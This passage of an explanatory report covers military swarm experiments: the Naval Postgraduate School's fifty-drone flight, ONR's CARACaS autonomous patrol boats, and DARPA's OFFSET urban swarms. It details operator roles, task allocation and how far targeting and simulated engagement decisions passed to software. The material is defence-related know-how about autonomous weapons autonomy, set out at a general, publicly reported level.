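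It is unclear whether any service adopted Perdix. The Pentagon's announcement said that the office was working with the services to move it into existing programmes. In 2021, an MIT Lincoln Laboratory anniversary booklet still described the flight data as helping researchers to "transition the system for operational use". This suggests that Perdix had not entered regular service more than four years after the test, although the booklet may have repeated an older description.

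## Two operators for fifty aircraft: the Naval Postgraduate School flight

The Naval Postgraduate School, the Navy's graduate university in Monterey, California, published a much fuller account of its swarm than the Pentagon did of Perdix. On 27 August 2015, fourteen months before the Perdix test, a team at the school flew fifty small aircraft at once over Camp Roberts. Two people controlled them. One gave the swarm its orders while the other watched for faults in individual aircraft. Many news reports wrongly said that one person controlled all fifty.

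The team had worked up to fifty quickly, flying 20 aircraft together in May and 30 in July, according to WVTF's *Follow The Leader* (2015). Timothy Chung, who led the project, and his colleagues described the August flight in a robotics conference paper, *Live-Fly, Large-Scale Field Experimentation for Large Numbers of Fixed-Wing UAVs* (Chung, Clement et al., 2016). According to the paper, each aircraft was a Zephyr II, a foam flying wing that weighs 2.5 kilograms and can fly for about 50 minutes. The team built it almost entirely from hobby parts and aimed to spend no more than $1,000 on each, not counting labour.

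### How the aircraft followed a leader

The fifty aircraft flew in two groups of 25, side by side. Within a group, each aircraft had its own altitude, 15 metres from the next, so they would stay apart even if the coordination software failed. On each Zephyr, a computer about as powerful as a smartphone worked out where to go, and a separate, ordinary autopilot flew the aircraft there.

The only group behaviour in the August flight was follow-the-leader. Chung and colleagues and Robohub's *Fifty planes in the air running ROS & Gazebo* (2015) together give the steps:

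1. The operator broadcasts one order to a whole group.
2. Each aircraft checks its own record of where the others are and takes the highest one in its group as the leader.
3. The leader flies around a preset oval track.
4. The others follow the leader's reported position, each at its own altitude.

This depended on up-to-date positions, so every aircraft broadcast its location ten times a second over Wi-Fi, and its health twice a second. The team also kept two other radio links to each aircraft for debugging and emergencies, one for flying it by hand and one that connected the ground directly to its autopilot.

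The lead drone reported its position, as every other aircraft did, and the rest used that position to steer. It gave no orders, although HuffPost UK's *Man Sets Record After Controlling An Entire Army Of Drones* said that it "controls the army".

The aircraft decided little among themselves. According to the conference paper, they must "negotiate among themselves" over who does what after a broadcast order, but in this flight they only compared altitudes. People had assigned those altitudes beforehand, so they had in effect picked the leaders too. Perdix drones that divided up a road had more to decide. Bates and Quick exclude groups that follow a leader, so they wouldn't call the fifty aircraft a swarm. The aircraft do qualify under the broader definition, because each follower adjusted its flight to another aircraft.

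This rule can fail when messages are lost, because an aircraft that hasn't received messages from the highest member of its group will follow a different one. Chung and colleagues found that fewer messages got through between the two groups than within them, but this probably did little harm because no aircraft had to follow a leader in the other group. Their published measurement of how well the followers kept formation covers a period with 20 aircraft, so it doesn't show how well all fifty did.

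### Where the single-operator story came from

Four days after the flight, the U.S. Navy's *ARSENL Reaches Its Ultimate Goal of 50 Autonomous UAVs in Flight* (2015) quoted Chung as saying that "two operators" had managed the aircraft's "behaviors and health". (ARSENL is the school's robotics laboratory.) The conference paper also describes two people, a swarm operator who gave the orders and a swarm monitor who watched the aircraft's health. Taranta and colleagues, looking back from a later programme, likewise refer to "a team of two".

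The claim that a single operator controlled the flight seems to come from Kevin Jones, an aeronautical engineer on the team. He told *New Scientist* that the flight was, to the team's knowledge, a world record for aircraft "under single operator control". HuffPost UK repeated the quotation. Gizmodo's *Watch the Biggest Ever Drone Swarm Take to the Sky*, which also drew on *New Scientist*, described all fifty as "controlled by a single person". Love also credited the magazine in *The Navy has figured out a way to pilot 50 drones* and wrote that the system let one person pilot fifty drones, even though he had interviewed Chung himself.

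Jones also co-wrote the paper that describes two people, so he was probably counting only the person who gave the orders. A Robohub article by the foundation behind the robotics software on the aircraft supports this reading, saying that "a single ground operator" ordered both groups into formation. The swarm operator did command all fifty aircraft, but the article leaves out the swarm monitor.

Elektor's *If you think one drone with rockets is scary…* (2015) made a different mistake, reporting that each group of 25 aircraft had its own operator. The Navy's announcement mentioned two operators and two groups, so this was an easy assumption to make. Inside Unmanned Systems correctly reported that two operators managed the aircraft.

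### Why the team divided the work by function

In earlier experiments, the team had used conventional ground-control screens, which show the flight data of each aircraft and let the operator control it individually. Chung and colleagues report that this stopped working with more than five or six aircraft. Operators became overloaded and tired, partly because they had to keep switching between aircraft and tasks.

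One remedy is to add operators and give each a share of the swarm. At five to ten aircraft per person, fifty aircraft would need five to ten operators, and a hundred would need twice as many. The operators would also have to coordinate with one another for any manoeuvre involving the whole swarm.

Instead, the team made both operators responsible for all fifty aircraft and gave each operator a different job and a different screen. The swarm operator can give an order to 25 aircraft as quickly as to five. The swarm monitor's job is harder to scale, because twice as many aircraft will tend to have twice as many faults. But the monitor can ignore aircraft that are working properly, and the swarm operator can keep commanding the others while the monitor deals with a faulty one.

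A formula called fan-out helps explain the old ceiling of five or six. It estimates how many robots one person can handle:

**Fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time**

Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to deal with the robot. Taranta and colleagues credit the measure to Olsen and Goodrich, who proposed it in 2003.

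Suppose an aircraft can operate unattended for 50 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention. During those 50 seconds, the operator can attend to five others. The formula therefore gives (50 + 10) / 10, or six aircraft. These times are invented, but research that Taranta and colleagues cite found a similar limit of eight to twelve robots per person.

Group orders raise the number far more than somewhat better autopilots do. Better autopilots could double the neglect time to 100 seconds, which gives (100 + 10) / 10, or eleven aircraft. If the operator instead spent the same 10 seconds on a single order to 25 aircraft, each aircraft would take only 0.4 seconds. With the original neglect time, the formula then gives (50 + 0.4) / 0.4, or 126.

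The figure of 126 is at best a rough estimate, because the formula assumes that the robots are alike and need attention one after another. In practice, two may need help at the same moment, and one has to wait. The formula also leaves out the time an operator needs to work out what is happening after switching to a new aircraft, which was part of the trouble the Monterey team had with its old screens. Some jobs also need close coordination. Taranta and colleagues give the example of two vehicles pushing a box by its corners, where the operator has to keep switching between them to push the box straight.

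In rare cases, an aircraft also needs far more attention than the average. If one Zephyr develops a fault that takes two minutes to resolve, a lone operator neglects the other 49 during that time. The swarm monitor was meant to handle such problems. Chung later managed OFFSET for DARPA, and Northrop Grumman's team in that programme again had different people issue orders and monitor aircraft health.

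### The people behind the two operators

Two operators for fifty aircraft is not the same as two people for fifty aircraft. Chung and colleagues list several other jobs:

- Pre-flight technicians inspected each aircraft, loaded its software and installed its batteries and camera.
- A launch operator and a launch crew got the aircraft into the air one at a time.
- A recovery crew collected them after landing and switched them off.
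- Post-flight technicians checked them for damage.

The team also had a pilot standing by to take over an aircraft in trouble, according to WVTF, which watched one of the earlier flights. The paper gives no headcount, but it mentions three pre-flight stations working at the same time, so there were presumably at least three technicians. Even with one person in each of the other jobs, the swarm needed several times as many people on the ground as at the controls. The U.S. Navy says professors, naval reservists, summer interns and students helped.

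Preparation was the biggest job. If each aircraft takes 20 minutes to check, fifty take 16 hours and 40 minutes. The team knew from experience that it had to prepare four aircraft for every three it wanted to fly, which raises the number to 67 and the time to more than 22 hours.

The team reduced this to a morning's work by cutting the checks to less than ten minutes per aircraft and running the three stations in parallel. It prepared 68 aircraft for the August flight, which at ten minutes each would take three stations about 3 hours and 47 minutes. The team had set aside nearly four hours.

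Launching used up much of the flying time, for the same reason as with the Coyotes. The launcher could launch an aircraft nearly every three seconds, but checks and delays raised the average interval to 33.5 seconds. The launches took just over 28 minutes in total, more than half of the first aircraft's battery life. All fifty aircraft were in the air together for about 9 minutes and 45 seconds.

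The team had to launch 51 aircraft to get fifty flying together. The fifth one launched began to behave strangely, and someone manually removed it from its group and landed it safely. The paper doesn't identify who landed it, but it was probably the standby pilot, since one of the reserve radio links was for manual flight.

### Ten against ten

The team's next goal was to have swarms fight each other. The Naval Postgraduate School's *A Swarm vs. Swarm Autonomous Systems Grand Challenge Competition* proposed a tournament with fifty aircraft on each side. In November 2016 the school tried ten against ten. The school said it planned a form of capture the flag, in which aircraft would score by landing near the opponents' flag and defenders would "tag" them in the air.

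The contest with Georgia Tech on 9 February 2017 was closer to a dogfight. Both teams used Zephyrs, so any difference in performance had to come mainly from the software. The aircraft were unarmed and tried to get behind their opponents. Georgia Tech says a computer on the ground determined when an aircraft was in position to attack. Defense Daily reports an "arbitrator", which may have been the same computer, ruled on whether attacks succeeded.

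A kill in this contest therefore meant reaching a good firing position, and did not show whether a real weapon would have hit. Finding the enemy was also much easier than it would be in combat, because each aircraft had the GPS positions of all the others. Georgia Tech expected cameras, radar and other sensors to supply that information in future.

The two teams flew three sorties. Ryan Fitzgerald, a Navy official, told a conference a week later that the Naval Postgraduate School had won. But Raymond Buettner, a professor at the school, said in the school's own account that its record was one win, one tie and one loss. His version is probably correct, because it is more detailed and less flattering to his own side.

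Don Davis, who headed the robotics and autonomy branch at Georgia Tech's research institute, said there was no human control apart from "high level commands" or "a message to engage". So a person could start the fighting, while the software flew the aircraft and almost certainly picked their opponents. Every aircraft on the other side counted as a target. Davis didn't say whether one message covered the whole engagement or each attack needed its own. A single message seems more likely, since the aim was to test the two sides' autonomous tactics against each other.

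A safety pilot could also take over any aircraft, and the autopilots had built-in limits on where they could fly. Much of the human influence on the tactics came before take-off, through software that engineers were still changing during the event. Georgia Tech's team at Camp Roberts emailed new code to three colleagues in Georgia, who tested it on powerful computers and sent it back for the team to load onto the aircraft.

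Fitzgerald said the school had planned to fly fifty aircraft on each side but cut the number because bad weather was coming. Jones saw no significant technical difference between ten against ten and fifty against fifty. That may be true of the software, but each side of fifty would have needed about as much preparation as the whole August 2015 flight. The fifty aircraft in that flight also stayed at separate altitudes, which would be much harder for a hundred aircraft trying to get behind one another.

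## Boats that divide tasks among themselves: CARACaS

The fifty aircraft at Camp Roberts kept apart by flying at different altitudes. Boats share one surface, often with ferries and yachts, so an uncrewed boat has to detect traffic and steer around it before it can be useful in a group. ONR's control system for such boats is CARACaS (Control Architecture for Robotic Agent Command and Sensing). NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) developed it with a Navy research centre and two companies, starting from software for Mars rovers. ONR tried it on groups of boats in 2014 and 2016. By the second trial, software had taken over noticing an intruder and sending a boat after it.

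### How one boat finds its way

Robert Brizzolara, who managed the programme for ONR, described the system in the Office of Naval Research's *Future Force* (2014), a science magazine. On each boat, CARACaS works in three steps:

1. Radar and paired cameras measure the range, speed and bearing of nearby vessels.
2. A slow planner uses the mission's goals and limits to plot a route that can cover hours or days. Every several seconds it passes a series of waypoints to a fast planner.
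3. The fast planner steers to each waypoint in turn, avoiding collisions and obeying the maritime rules of the road.

The boat needs the slow planner to plan hours ahead, which the fast one can't do. It also needs the fast planner because it may not detect a hazard until the hazard is too close for the slow one to react in time.

The fast planner compares the speeds and headings the boat could take and rules out the dangerous or illegal ones. Suppose the boat is heading north and a ferry is crossing from the right. Holding course would cause a collision. Speeding up to cross in front of the ferry might be safe, but under the rules the boat should avoid that. Slowing down or turning right to pass behind the ferry is safe and legal.

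In 2011, ONR showed on the water that a boat could head for a waypoint while following the collision rules and avoiding other vessels. In spring 2014, Brizzolara said that cooperative decision-making among several boats and merging their sensor data still needed work. That August, ONR put thirteen boats on a river together.

### Thirteen boats on the James River

The 2014 demonstration lasted two weeks on the James River in Virginia. The boats escorted a research ship, the Relentless, through water that stood in for a narrow strait such as Hormuz. De Luce (2014), in *US Navy to deploy armed, robotic patrol boats*, reports that five boats guarded the ship while eight others "were ordered to investigate" a suspicious vessel. The eight boats encircled the vessel, and the Relentless moved on.

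A person probably chose which boat to treat as a suspect. *Inside the Navy's Secret Swarm Robot Experiment* (Tucker, 2014) reports that a helicopter crew spotted a boat that seemed to be getting too close to the ship. After someone relayed messages, the escorts began to move. They detected the boat with their own radar and infrared sensors, closed in around it, and used loudspeakers and flashing lights to warn it off. Tucker doesn't identify who received the crew's report or who gave the order.

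It is less clear who chose which boats would go. Defense Daily later reported that each of the 13 boats decided on its own whether to escort the ship or encircle the intruder. That could be true even if a helicopter crew pointed out the intruder. But the neat split into five and eight suggests that people had assigned the roles in advance, especially since the two groups were different types of boat.

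Defense One's *Navy puts autonomous 'swarmboats' into action* (2014) identifies the groups as five unmanned surface vehicles and eight "high-speed maneuvering surface targets", which the Navy uses to play attackers in tests. The sources disagree about how many of the 13 were autonomous:

- The Office of Naval Research's *The Future Is Now* (2014) mentions "as many as 13" boats under autonomous or remote control, with no breakdown.
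- Anderson (2014), in *First-of-a-Kind Anti-swarm Technology Protects U.S. Navy Ships*, writes that all 13 carried CARACaS.
- Naval Technology counts five boats working together, alongside crewed and remotely controlled vessels.
- A Navy photo caption republished by NDU Press describes four of the target boats as "remotely operated".

Most likely, five boats were autonomous and eight were under remote control. A person can still steer a boat that has CARACaS on board. JPL's *Fast Formation Control for Multiple Autonomous Seaborne Test Vehicles*, which describes a later project, reports that the Navy mostly ran its target boats by remote control, with one operator for each.

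If that count is right, people may have steered the boats that surrounded the suspect. De Luce writes that the group of eight surrounded it, and a Navy caption republished by Federal News Network describes eight target boats moving to "blocking positions". Naval Technology instead reports that the five autonomous boats did both the escorting and the surrounding. The boats may have changed roles between runs, since the Navy tried several scenarios over the two weeks. A caption in Anderson's article says that in one scenario the target boats simulated blocking access to a port.

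Rear Admiral Matthew Klunder, then the chief of naval research, said that a manoeuvre that had needed 40 people now needed one. A patrol boat normally has a crew of three or four, so 13 boats would need at least 39 people, which probably explains the figure of 40. But eight remotely controlled boats with an operator each would need eight people, plus the supervisor and the helicopter crew. His figure of one therefore seems to count only the supervisor of a fully autonomous group, not everyone who controlled boats on the river.

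Brizzolara told reporters that a boat would go "dead in the water" if it lost contact with its operators. People also had two separate links for stopping a boat that malfunctioned. Stopping when contact is lost is a sensible precaution on a river in Virginia, but in a real strait an enemy could halt the whole escort by jamming the radios.

Klunder said that these boats would have saved the USS Cole, the destroyer that suicide bombers attacked from a small boat in Yemen in 2000, killing 17 sailors. The James River trial is weak evidence for that, because the helicopter crew identified the threat in the trial. The bombers' boat came alongside the Cole while it was refuelling in a harbour, so the defenders would first have had to recognise the boat as a threat.

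### Four boats in Chesapeake Bay

The Office of Naval Research's (ONR's) second demonstration came closer to the Cole problem. From 6 September to 3 October 2016, four boats patrolled a harbour-sized area in the lower Chesapeake Bay and responded to vessels that entered it. ONR's *Autonomous Swarmboats* (2016) reports that engineers had added task allocation among the boats, new behaviours and automatic classification of vessels from camera images.

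Wolf, Rahmani and colleagues (2017), who developed the software at JPL, list four main behaviours. In Patrol, a boat looks for vessels entering the area. In Track, it monitors their positions. In Inspect, it examines a vessel to infer its intent, and in Trail, it follows a suspect vessel.

The boats shared a "world model", a record of the vessels in the area and of each boat's health and availability. CARACaS used this to work out which tasks were needed and divide them among the boats. When an unknown vessel entered the area, the boats selected one of the group to approach it. That boat classified the vessel as harmless or suspicious and sent this classification to the others, so that they could help track it or continue patrolling. If a vessel appeared or left, or a boat became unavailable, the software made a new task list and divided the work again.

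ONR's announcement doesn't give the rule for choosing which boat to send. The obvious rule, sending the nearest one, can pull a boat away from a task it is already doing. Suppose boat A is trailing one suspect when a second vessel enters close to it, and boat B is free but further away. The nearest-boat rule would make A abandon its suspect. Software that considers all the tasks together can keep A on its suspect and send B.

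Brizzolara told reporters that during the trial the group assigned one boat to track and trail the first intruder. When a second intruder arrived a few minutes later, the group assigned another boat to it. Motherboard adds that the remaining two boats held back. The 2014 boats could escort or encircle a vessel, but the 2016 group could split up to follow two vessels separately.

The classification was a more limited achievement because, according to Motherboard, the researchers had loaded the boats with images of the "enemy" vessels beforehand. The trial therefore shows that the boats could recognise vessels they had been prepared for, in real conditions on the water. It is much weaker evidence that they could infer hostile intent from an unfamiliar boat, since a fishing boat packed with explosives may look exactly like any other fishing boat.

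If the software labels a harmless boat suspicious, the group sends a patrol boat to it unnecessarily, and a supervisor may notice. But if it labels an attacker harmless, the patrol boats move on and the supervisor has little reason to check. ONR's announcement gives no error rate for either kind of mistake.

### The decision that moved into software

| Decision | James River, 2014 | Chesapeake Bay, 2016 |
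|---|---|---|
| Mission and area | People | People |
| What counts as suspicious | People, judging by what they saw | People, through images loaded beforehand |
| Which vessel to investigate | A helicopter crew pointed it out | Software |
| Which boats go | Unclear: people, or each boat for itself | The boats, as a group |
| Whether to fire | Nobody fired | The boats were unarmed |
| When to stop | People, or automatically if a boat lost contact | People at remote stations could intervene |

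In 2014, a person had to designate a vessel, but in 2016 the software sent a boat to inspect any vessel that entered the area. The boats could then begin trailing it without another check by a person, though this was a decision to follow the vessel, not to attack it. Wolf and colleagues write that the boats never required a human "in the loop" to give them tasks during the mission. People supervised over low-bandwidth links and could deal with exceptions.

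### Who would fire the guns

The boats on the James River carried several payloads, including .50-calibre machine guns, but no one fired a shot. Klunder said that the Navy had "every intention" of using such boats to engage threats. He promised that a human would always be in the loop for the "designation of the target" and for its destruction.

In its narrower 2014 announcement, ONR said that a sailor supervising the mission would have to initiate any weapons fire, but didn't mention designation. Defense One reported that a sailor operating a boat remotely would control the weapons. These arrangements could differ greatly in practice, because a sailor operating one boat can concentrate on what is in front of its gun, while a supervisor has to keep track of the whole group.

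The missing word matters because of the 2016 trial. If "designation" includes labelling a vessel suspicious, software was already doing part of it then. If it means only the final choice of what to shoot, Klunder's promise still holds, but the sailor could be choosing from a list the software drew up.

The "loop" terms are confusing here because people applied them to different kinds of decisions. Anderson describes the operator as "on the loop" because no one had to direct every movement. JPL's *USV Swarm II Demo, 2016* (2016) goes further and credits the software with "eliminating the need for an operator in the loop". This doesn't conflict with Klunder's statement, because it refers to assigning tasks to the boats and his was about weapons.

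ONR told Freedberg that it had not settled when a robot could be trusted to fire a weapon (*Naval Drones 'Swarm,' But Who Pulls The Trigger?*, 2014). Neither trial helped to answer that question. None of the accounts describes a sailor being asked to approve or refuse a shot, even a simulated one. A useful test would send in several vessels at once, some of them harmless, and measure how long the sailor took to decide and how often the sailor was right.

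### Teaching the target boats to attack

Klunder expected the Navy to have the escort system in operation within a year of the 2014 trial. In December 2016 ONR was still planning more development before it scheduled another test, according to Defense Daily. By then the Navy had another use for CARACaS, in the target boats that play the enemy in tests of ships and tactics. It wanted one person to command several of these boats, and eventually wanted a fully autonomous "red team", or mock opponent.

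*Swarms of Pirates* (Vander Hook, Seto and colleagues, 2022) describes the new version. An operator steers a "virtual leader", an imaginary boat with a speed and heading, and chooses a formation. Each real boat keeps a set distance and direction from the imaginary one. Unlike the real leader that the aircraft followed at Camp Roberts, a virtual leader can't break down.

Changing formation is harder, because two boats may have to swap places at speed. The Navy's existing radio system let the boats share only their operating mode, position and velocity, three to ten times a second. It didn't transmit their intended paths, so each boat had to infer these from the others' movements. In the 2018 tests, four boats travelled at up to 25 knots, a speed at which a boat covers about 1.3 to 4.3 metres between updates, depending on the update rate. To avoid a collision, each boat does part of the swerving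 and relies on the other to do the rest.

The software made fewer decisions for the target boats than for the patrol boats of 2016. A person chose the formation, direction and speed, and the software worked out how to get each boat into place. This makes sense for a test, where the Navy wants an attack it can plan and repeat.

In 2019 the JPL system beat a rival in a head-to-head contest. Vander Hook and colleagues report a perfect run, with no hazardous manoeuvres under autonomous control. They developed the winning system and didn't have the rival's data, so their account doesn't show how close the contest was. The project ended in December 2020, when the team handed over the code. The system was then entering use with the target fleet.

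The boats usually carried a safety driver who could override the software. The Navy left the driver ashore for live-fire exercises, in rough seas, and when the boats would be moving too fast or too close together for a person to react in time.

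## Commanding a swarm by tactics and mission plans: DARPA's OFFSET

People chose more of the swarm's tasks in DARPA's OFFSET programme (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) than they did with ONR's boats in Chesapeake Bay, which drew up their own list of tasks whenever a vessel entered the area. In OFFSET, people watched what the swarm found in a mock town and chose its next task from a library of "tactics", the programme's word for plays, such as surveying or surrounding a building.

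OFFSET ran from 2017 to 2021. According to DARPA's *OFFSET Swarm Systems Integrators Demonstrate Tactics to Conduct Urban Raid* (2020), the programme aimed to use swarms of up to 250 vehicles to help small ground units in cities, where buildings hide dangers and interfere with radio links. Two teams built rival systems. Raytheon BBN, a research company within Raytheon, the defence firm, led the team behind CCAST (Command and Control of Aggregate Swarm Tactics), and Northrop Grumman built RISE. Smaller firms and universities supplied individual tactics, vehicles and interfaces.

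DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) counts six field experiments. The first took place at a New York Fire Department training site and the other five at military training grounds. Taranta and colleagues number the New York event FX-0, and the pandemic forced DARPA to cancel FX-5, so the sixth and last experiment is FX-6.

FX-6 took place in November 2021 at Fort Campbell, Tennessee, in a mock town about 300 metres across with some 45 buildings. In the scenario, an enemy held the town and was developing a weaponised disease there. The swarm had to scout the town, isolate the main targets, raid buildings and seize key ground.

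### From a mission to a movement

OFFSET divided the software into layers, so that someone planning a raid didn't have to think about motors:

1. The mission is what the unit wants to achieve, such as finding and securing an enemy leader.
2. A tactic organises several vehicles to do part of the mission, such as scanning a district from above.
3. A primitive is something a single vehicle does, such as moving to a point.
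4. An algorithm works with the sensors and motors. One estimates the vehicle's position, for example, and another steers it around obstacles.

One order for RISE's "overhead scan" tactic can produce dozens of movement commands. The operator outlines an area, and the software splits it into small regions and creates a move-to command for each. At the default spacing of 10 metres, an area of 100 by 50 metres needs about 50 commands. The software divides them among five aircraft unless the operator asks for a different number.

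As with Perdix, programmers decided in advance what an operator could ask for, but they could also change the library of tactics during an experiment. At Fort Campbell, the Northrop Grumman team wanted aircraft with low batteries to fly to a collection point instead of landing wherever they found a clear spot. Engineers rewrote the landing tactic and tested it in simulation within two hours, and more than 70 aircraft used it the same day.

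### One order through CCAST

Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, describe how CCAST's swarm commander gave orders. The commander worked in a room with no view of the swarm and wore a virtual reality headset, which showed the town as a model on a table with an icon for each vehicle. An order to survey a building went through these steps:

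1. The commander points a hand controller at the building and selects the Surveil tactic from a menu.
2. A central program called the dispatcher picks vehicles that are close to the building and have the right equipment. The outside of a building needs a set number of drones with forward-facing cameras and one with a downward-facing camera.
3. Each drone plans its own route. It climbs above the roofs and trees, flies to the building and descends to inspect the walls.
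4. The drones send what they find to the dispatcher, which passes it on to the commander's headset.
5. The drones return to the launch area when they finish. If one runs low on battery before then, another can take over.

The commander chose the building and the task, and the software assigned drones and planned their routes. The commander could also select drones individually or by labelled group, but selecting them individually took longer.

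When many drones took off at once, some blocked each other's way. A blocked drone first tried to free itself. If it stayed stuck, the commander could stop it, call it back, or send a Nudge, which made it climb a little before planning a new route. The headset announced failed tactics aloud, but Adams and colleagues mention no such alert for a blocked drone, so the commander may have had to notice the problem without one.

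To start a mission, the commander normally used a plan that the team had written and tested in simulation. The plan grouped tactics under "signals", and the commander triggered each signal when the time seemed right. One signal might send drones to survey the west side of town, and another might send drones to survey the east side. Keeping the groups of drones in separate areas reduced the risk of mid-air collisions.

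The commander could launch dozens of vehicles quickly with a mission plan, but couldn't easily change the plan's structure during the mission. If the swarm found something unexpected, the commander usually issued new tactics instead.

### Drawing orders in RISE

The RISE operator at Fort Campbell used a mouse to draw symbols on a laptop map. A circle meant an overhead scan, and a square meant that vehicles should take up and hold positions around a place. The operator could also chain tactics, so that one started when another succeeded or when a timer ran out.

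In one opening plan, three fixed-wing aircraft scanned the town from high up. A minute later, quadcopters (drones with four rotors) began scanning three smaller areas. After another minute, ground vehicles set off for two zones in the north along routes the operator had drawn. The plan needed nine tactics and 14 drawn areas, routes and other markings. The operator also had to mark no-go zones around trees that were missing from the software's map.

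RISE divided up the work by auction. The planning software announced each job, and the vehicles sent bids based on their distance, battery level and condition. The software compared the bids and assigned the jobs.

This resembles the auctions in Scharre's leaderless arrangement, except that one program on the ground picked every winner. Taranta and colleagues preferred this because people could tell which vehicles would take a job and it kept radio traffic down. But if the program failed, nobody could command the swarm.

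At Fort Benning, Georgia, the Northrop Grumman team tried a leaderless alternative to the central auction, built by Heron Systems. It let a vehicle that had lost contact with the operator take on work through its neighbours. RISE still kept the central auction as its standard method.

Both OFFSET systems were therefore more centralised than Perdix, whose drones divided the work among themselves. RISE involved more vehicles and a harder environment than the Perdix test, but a larger swarm doesn't necessarily have more collective autonomy.

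The two systems differed more in their radio networks. CCAST used LTE, a mobile phone standard, and each vehicle needed a line of sight to the base station. Neighbouring drones couldn't exchange messages directly, which made collisions more likely if one lost its connection.

RISE first used Wi-Fi, but the concrete buildings created large dead zones. The team switched to a mesh network, in which vehicles relay messages for one another. The standard messaging software overloaded the mesh when there were more than a few tens of vehicles, so the engineers wrote their own. After that, the network could keep working if it lost a ground radio, but the swarm still depended on the central planning program.

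### Two jobs called "swarm commander"

The Northrop Grumman team divided its people into five roles:

- The swarm commander set the objectives and changed the plan as the mission went on, but gave no orders directly to the swarm.
- The swarm operator turned the plan into tactics and sent them.
- The swarm health engineer looked for faults in the network and the vehicles.
- The field operations officer was responsible for safety and for getting vehicles out and back.
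- Field support staff recovered the vehicles and prepared them to go out again.

CCAST's swarm commander had roughly the same job as RISE's swarm operator. Adams and colleagues describe the commander as the only human responsible for deploying the swarm, but they also mention a team member who told the commander which plans and tactics to issue, for example to survey a particular building. So in both teams, the person at the controls could be carrying out someone else's decision.

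### What one operator did with 174 vehicles

Taranta and colleagues report that one user controlled 174 physical vehicles at Fort Campbell, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. That is more than three times as many as the Naval Postgraduate School flew in 2015, and they operated in a much more crowded place. The team brought 274 vehicles and used more of them as the two-week event went on, but never reached DARPA's goal of 250 in an official experiment. It attributes the shortfall to logistics rather than the technology.

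Adams and colleagues list 181 vehicles for the Northrop Grumman team in the final session. The team probably set out 181 and got 174 of them working.

As at Camp Roberts, running the swarm took many more people than were at the controls. Northrop Grumman had a commander, an operator, a health engineer and a field operations officer, plus eight or nine support staff. That is about 14 vehicles per person, or fewer if you count the people who ran the exercise. The four leading team members were experts in RISE, so the result doesn't show what an ordinary soldier could do after a short course.

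The vehicles mostly scouted. The ground vehicles couldn't determine their position accurately enough to drive through doorways, so the team largely stayed in the first phase of the mission. The team tried to engage hostiles and enter buildings but often failed. At times the operator had no useful order to give, and vehicles stood idle.

Taranta and colleagues attribute the idle time to faulty hardware and insufficient automation, not to the interface. They may be right, but the idle time still limits what can be concluded from the figure of 174. They had asked whether one operator could command more than 150 vehicles "in tactical maneuvers". The trial is good evidence that one person can send that many out to scout, but weak evidence about an assault, where the operator would have to coordinate vehicles closely and react to an enemy.

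DARPA also described larger "combined collaborative operations" with more than 300 vehicles from both teams, but these operated as two separate swarms side by side. In these joint sessions, the organisers gave each team half of the town, and the teams had no direct communication with each other. CCAST's commanders could see where the other team's vehicles were, but one of them said that they "largely ignored" the other team.

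### How a printed tag became a target

The swarms looked for AprilTags, printed patterns similar to simple QR codes. Each pattern contains a number, which the software looked up to find what the tag represented. A tag could represent a civilian, a hostile fighter, a bomb, a medic or a clue about the enemy leader. For FX-6, the organisers put 1,901 different tags around the town, on walls, on the ground and on boxes.

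Many of these tags had two parts. A vehicle could read the outer part from further away, but that part usually showed only that the tag represented a person or an object. The vehicle had to come closer to read the inner part, which showed whether the person was hostile, friendly or harmless.

Some tags had a Bluetooth radio, and the vehicles carried Bluetooth transmitters that simulated weapons or jammers. To "neutralise" a hostile, a vehicle with the right simulated payload had to come within radio range. Some targets needed several vehicles at the same time. A hostile or a bomb could also neutralise the vehicle first, and the vehicle then could not continue the mission until a simulated medic revived it.

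Recognising a tag is much easier than recognising a combatant. The tag's pattern is designed for cameras, and the organisers had assigned each number one meaning in advance, so the swarm never had to judge who was hostile. A real person with a rifle might be a soldier, a police officer or a farmer. A soldier who surrenders is no longer a lawful target but may look almost the same as a minute earlier.

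Adams and colleagues explain that the tags let the teams concentrate on making the swarms larger. They expect that software using real sensors could make more false identifications. The commander might then have to consider the software's estimate of how likely each identification is to be correct, which could add to the workload.

Checking a target by eye would also have been difficult in CCAST. The team had tried live video in earlier experiments, but the pictures were poor, bandwidth was limited and vehicles often lost contact. Vehicles inside buildings had no connection at all. RISE, by contrast, let the operator open a vehicle's video.

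### Automatic responses and human orders

| Event | Automatic response | What a person could do |
|---|---|---|
| A camera reads a tag | Both systems looked up its meaning and reported it | Send vehicles for a closer look |
| A vehicle finds a hostile | In CCAST, the tag's meaning triggered a response; in RISE, onboard software handled most interactions with tags | Order RISE to neutralise it, or move CCAST vehicles into range |
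| A hostile neutralises a CCAST vehicle | A ground vehicle drove to a medic if the swarm had found one; an aircraft flew back to the launch area | Move the vehicle, but not give it a mission tactic until a medic revived it |
| A CCAST vehicle gets stuck | It tried to find a way out | Nudge it, stop it or call it back |
| A battery runs low | CCAST could send a replacement; RISE landed the aircraft | Choose RISE's collection point |

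The second row matters most for human control. In CCAST, matching a tag to its meaning "triggers any necessary vehicle responses", according to Adams and colleagues. They describe no step in which the commander approved a simulated attack. The commander influenced the outcome earlier by sending vehicles with suitable payloads where hostiles might be. For difficult targets, the commander also had to steer vehicles into exactly the right position.

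RISE had a tactic called "secure artifact", with which the operator could order the swarm to neutralise a threat. The operator drew a symbol to mark the target, and the software chose the object closest to it. If the symbol was badly placed, the software could have chosen the wrong object.

RISE vehicles apparently didn't always need that order. Taranta and colleagues describe how a vehicle's software could interrupt a journey to engage a danger it couldn't escape. They give this as an example of the design and don't report whether or how often it happened at Fort Campbell.

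Neither team describes a rule that a person had to approve every simulated attack, so OFFSET doesn't show how well one would work.

RISE had a clearer way to stop its swarm than CCAST did. The RISE operator could use a separate radio channel to make all the aircraft land and switch off their motors, even if the mesh network failed. CCAST's commander could recall vehicles, but the order depended on the same LTE network as everything else.

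### What went wrong at Fort Campbell

That dependence caused trouble on 17 November. The LTE network failed repeatedly during the first hour and a half of one session, and after each restart the team also had to restart the dispatcher and every vehicle. When the drones finally took off, the wind was gusting at up to 28 miles per hour, and drones of an older model began falling out of the sky. The commander's headset was receiving no data from the vehicles at the time, so the commander could not start recalling the remaining drones of that model until the data came back several minutes later.

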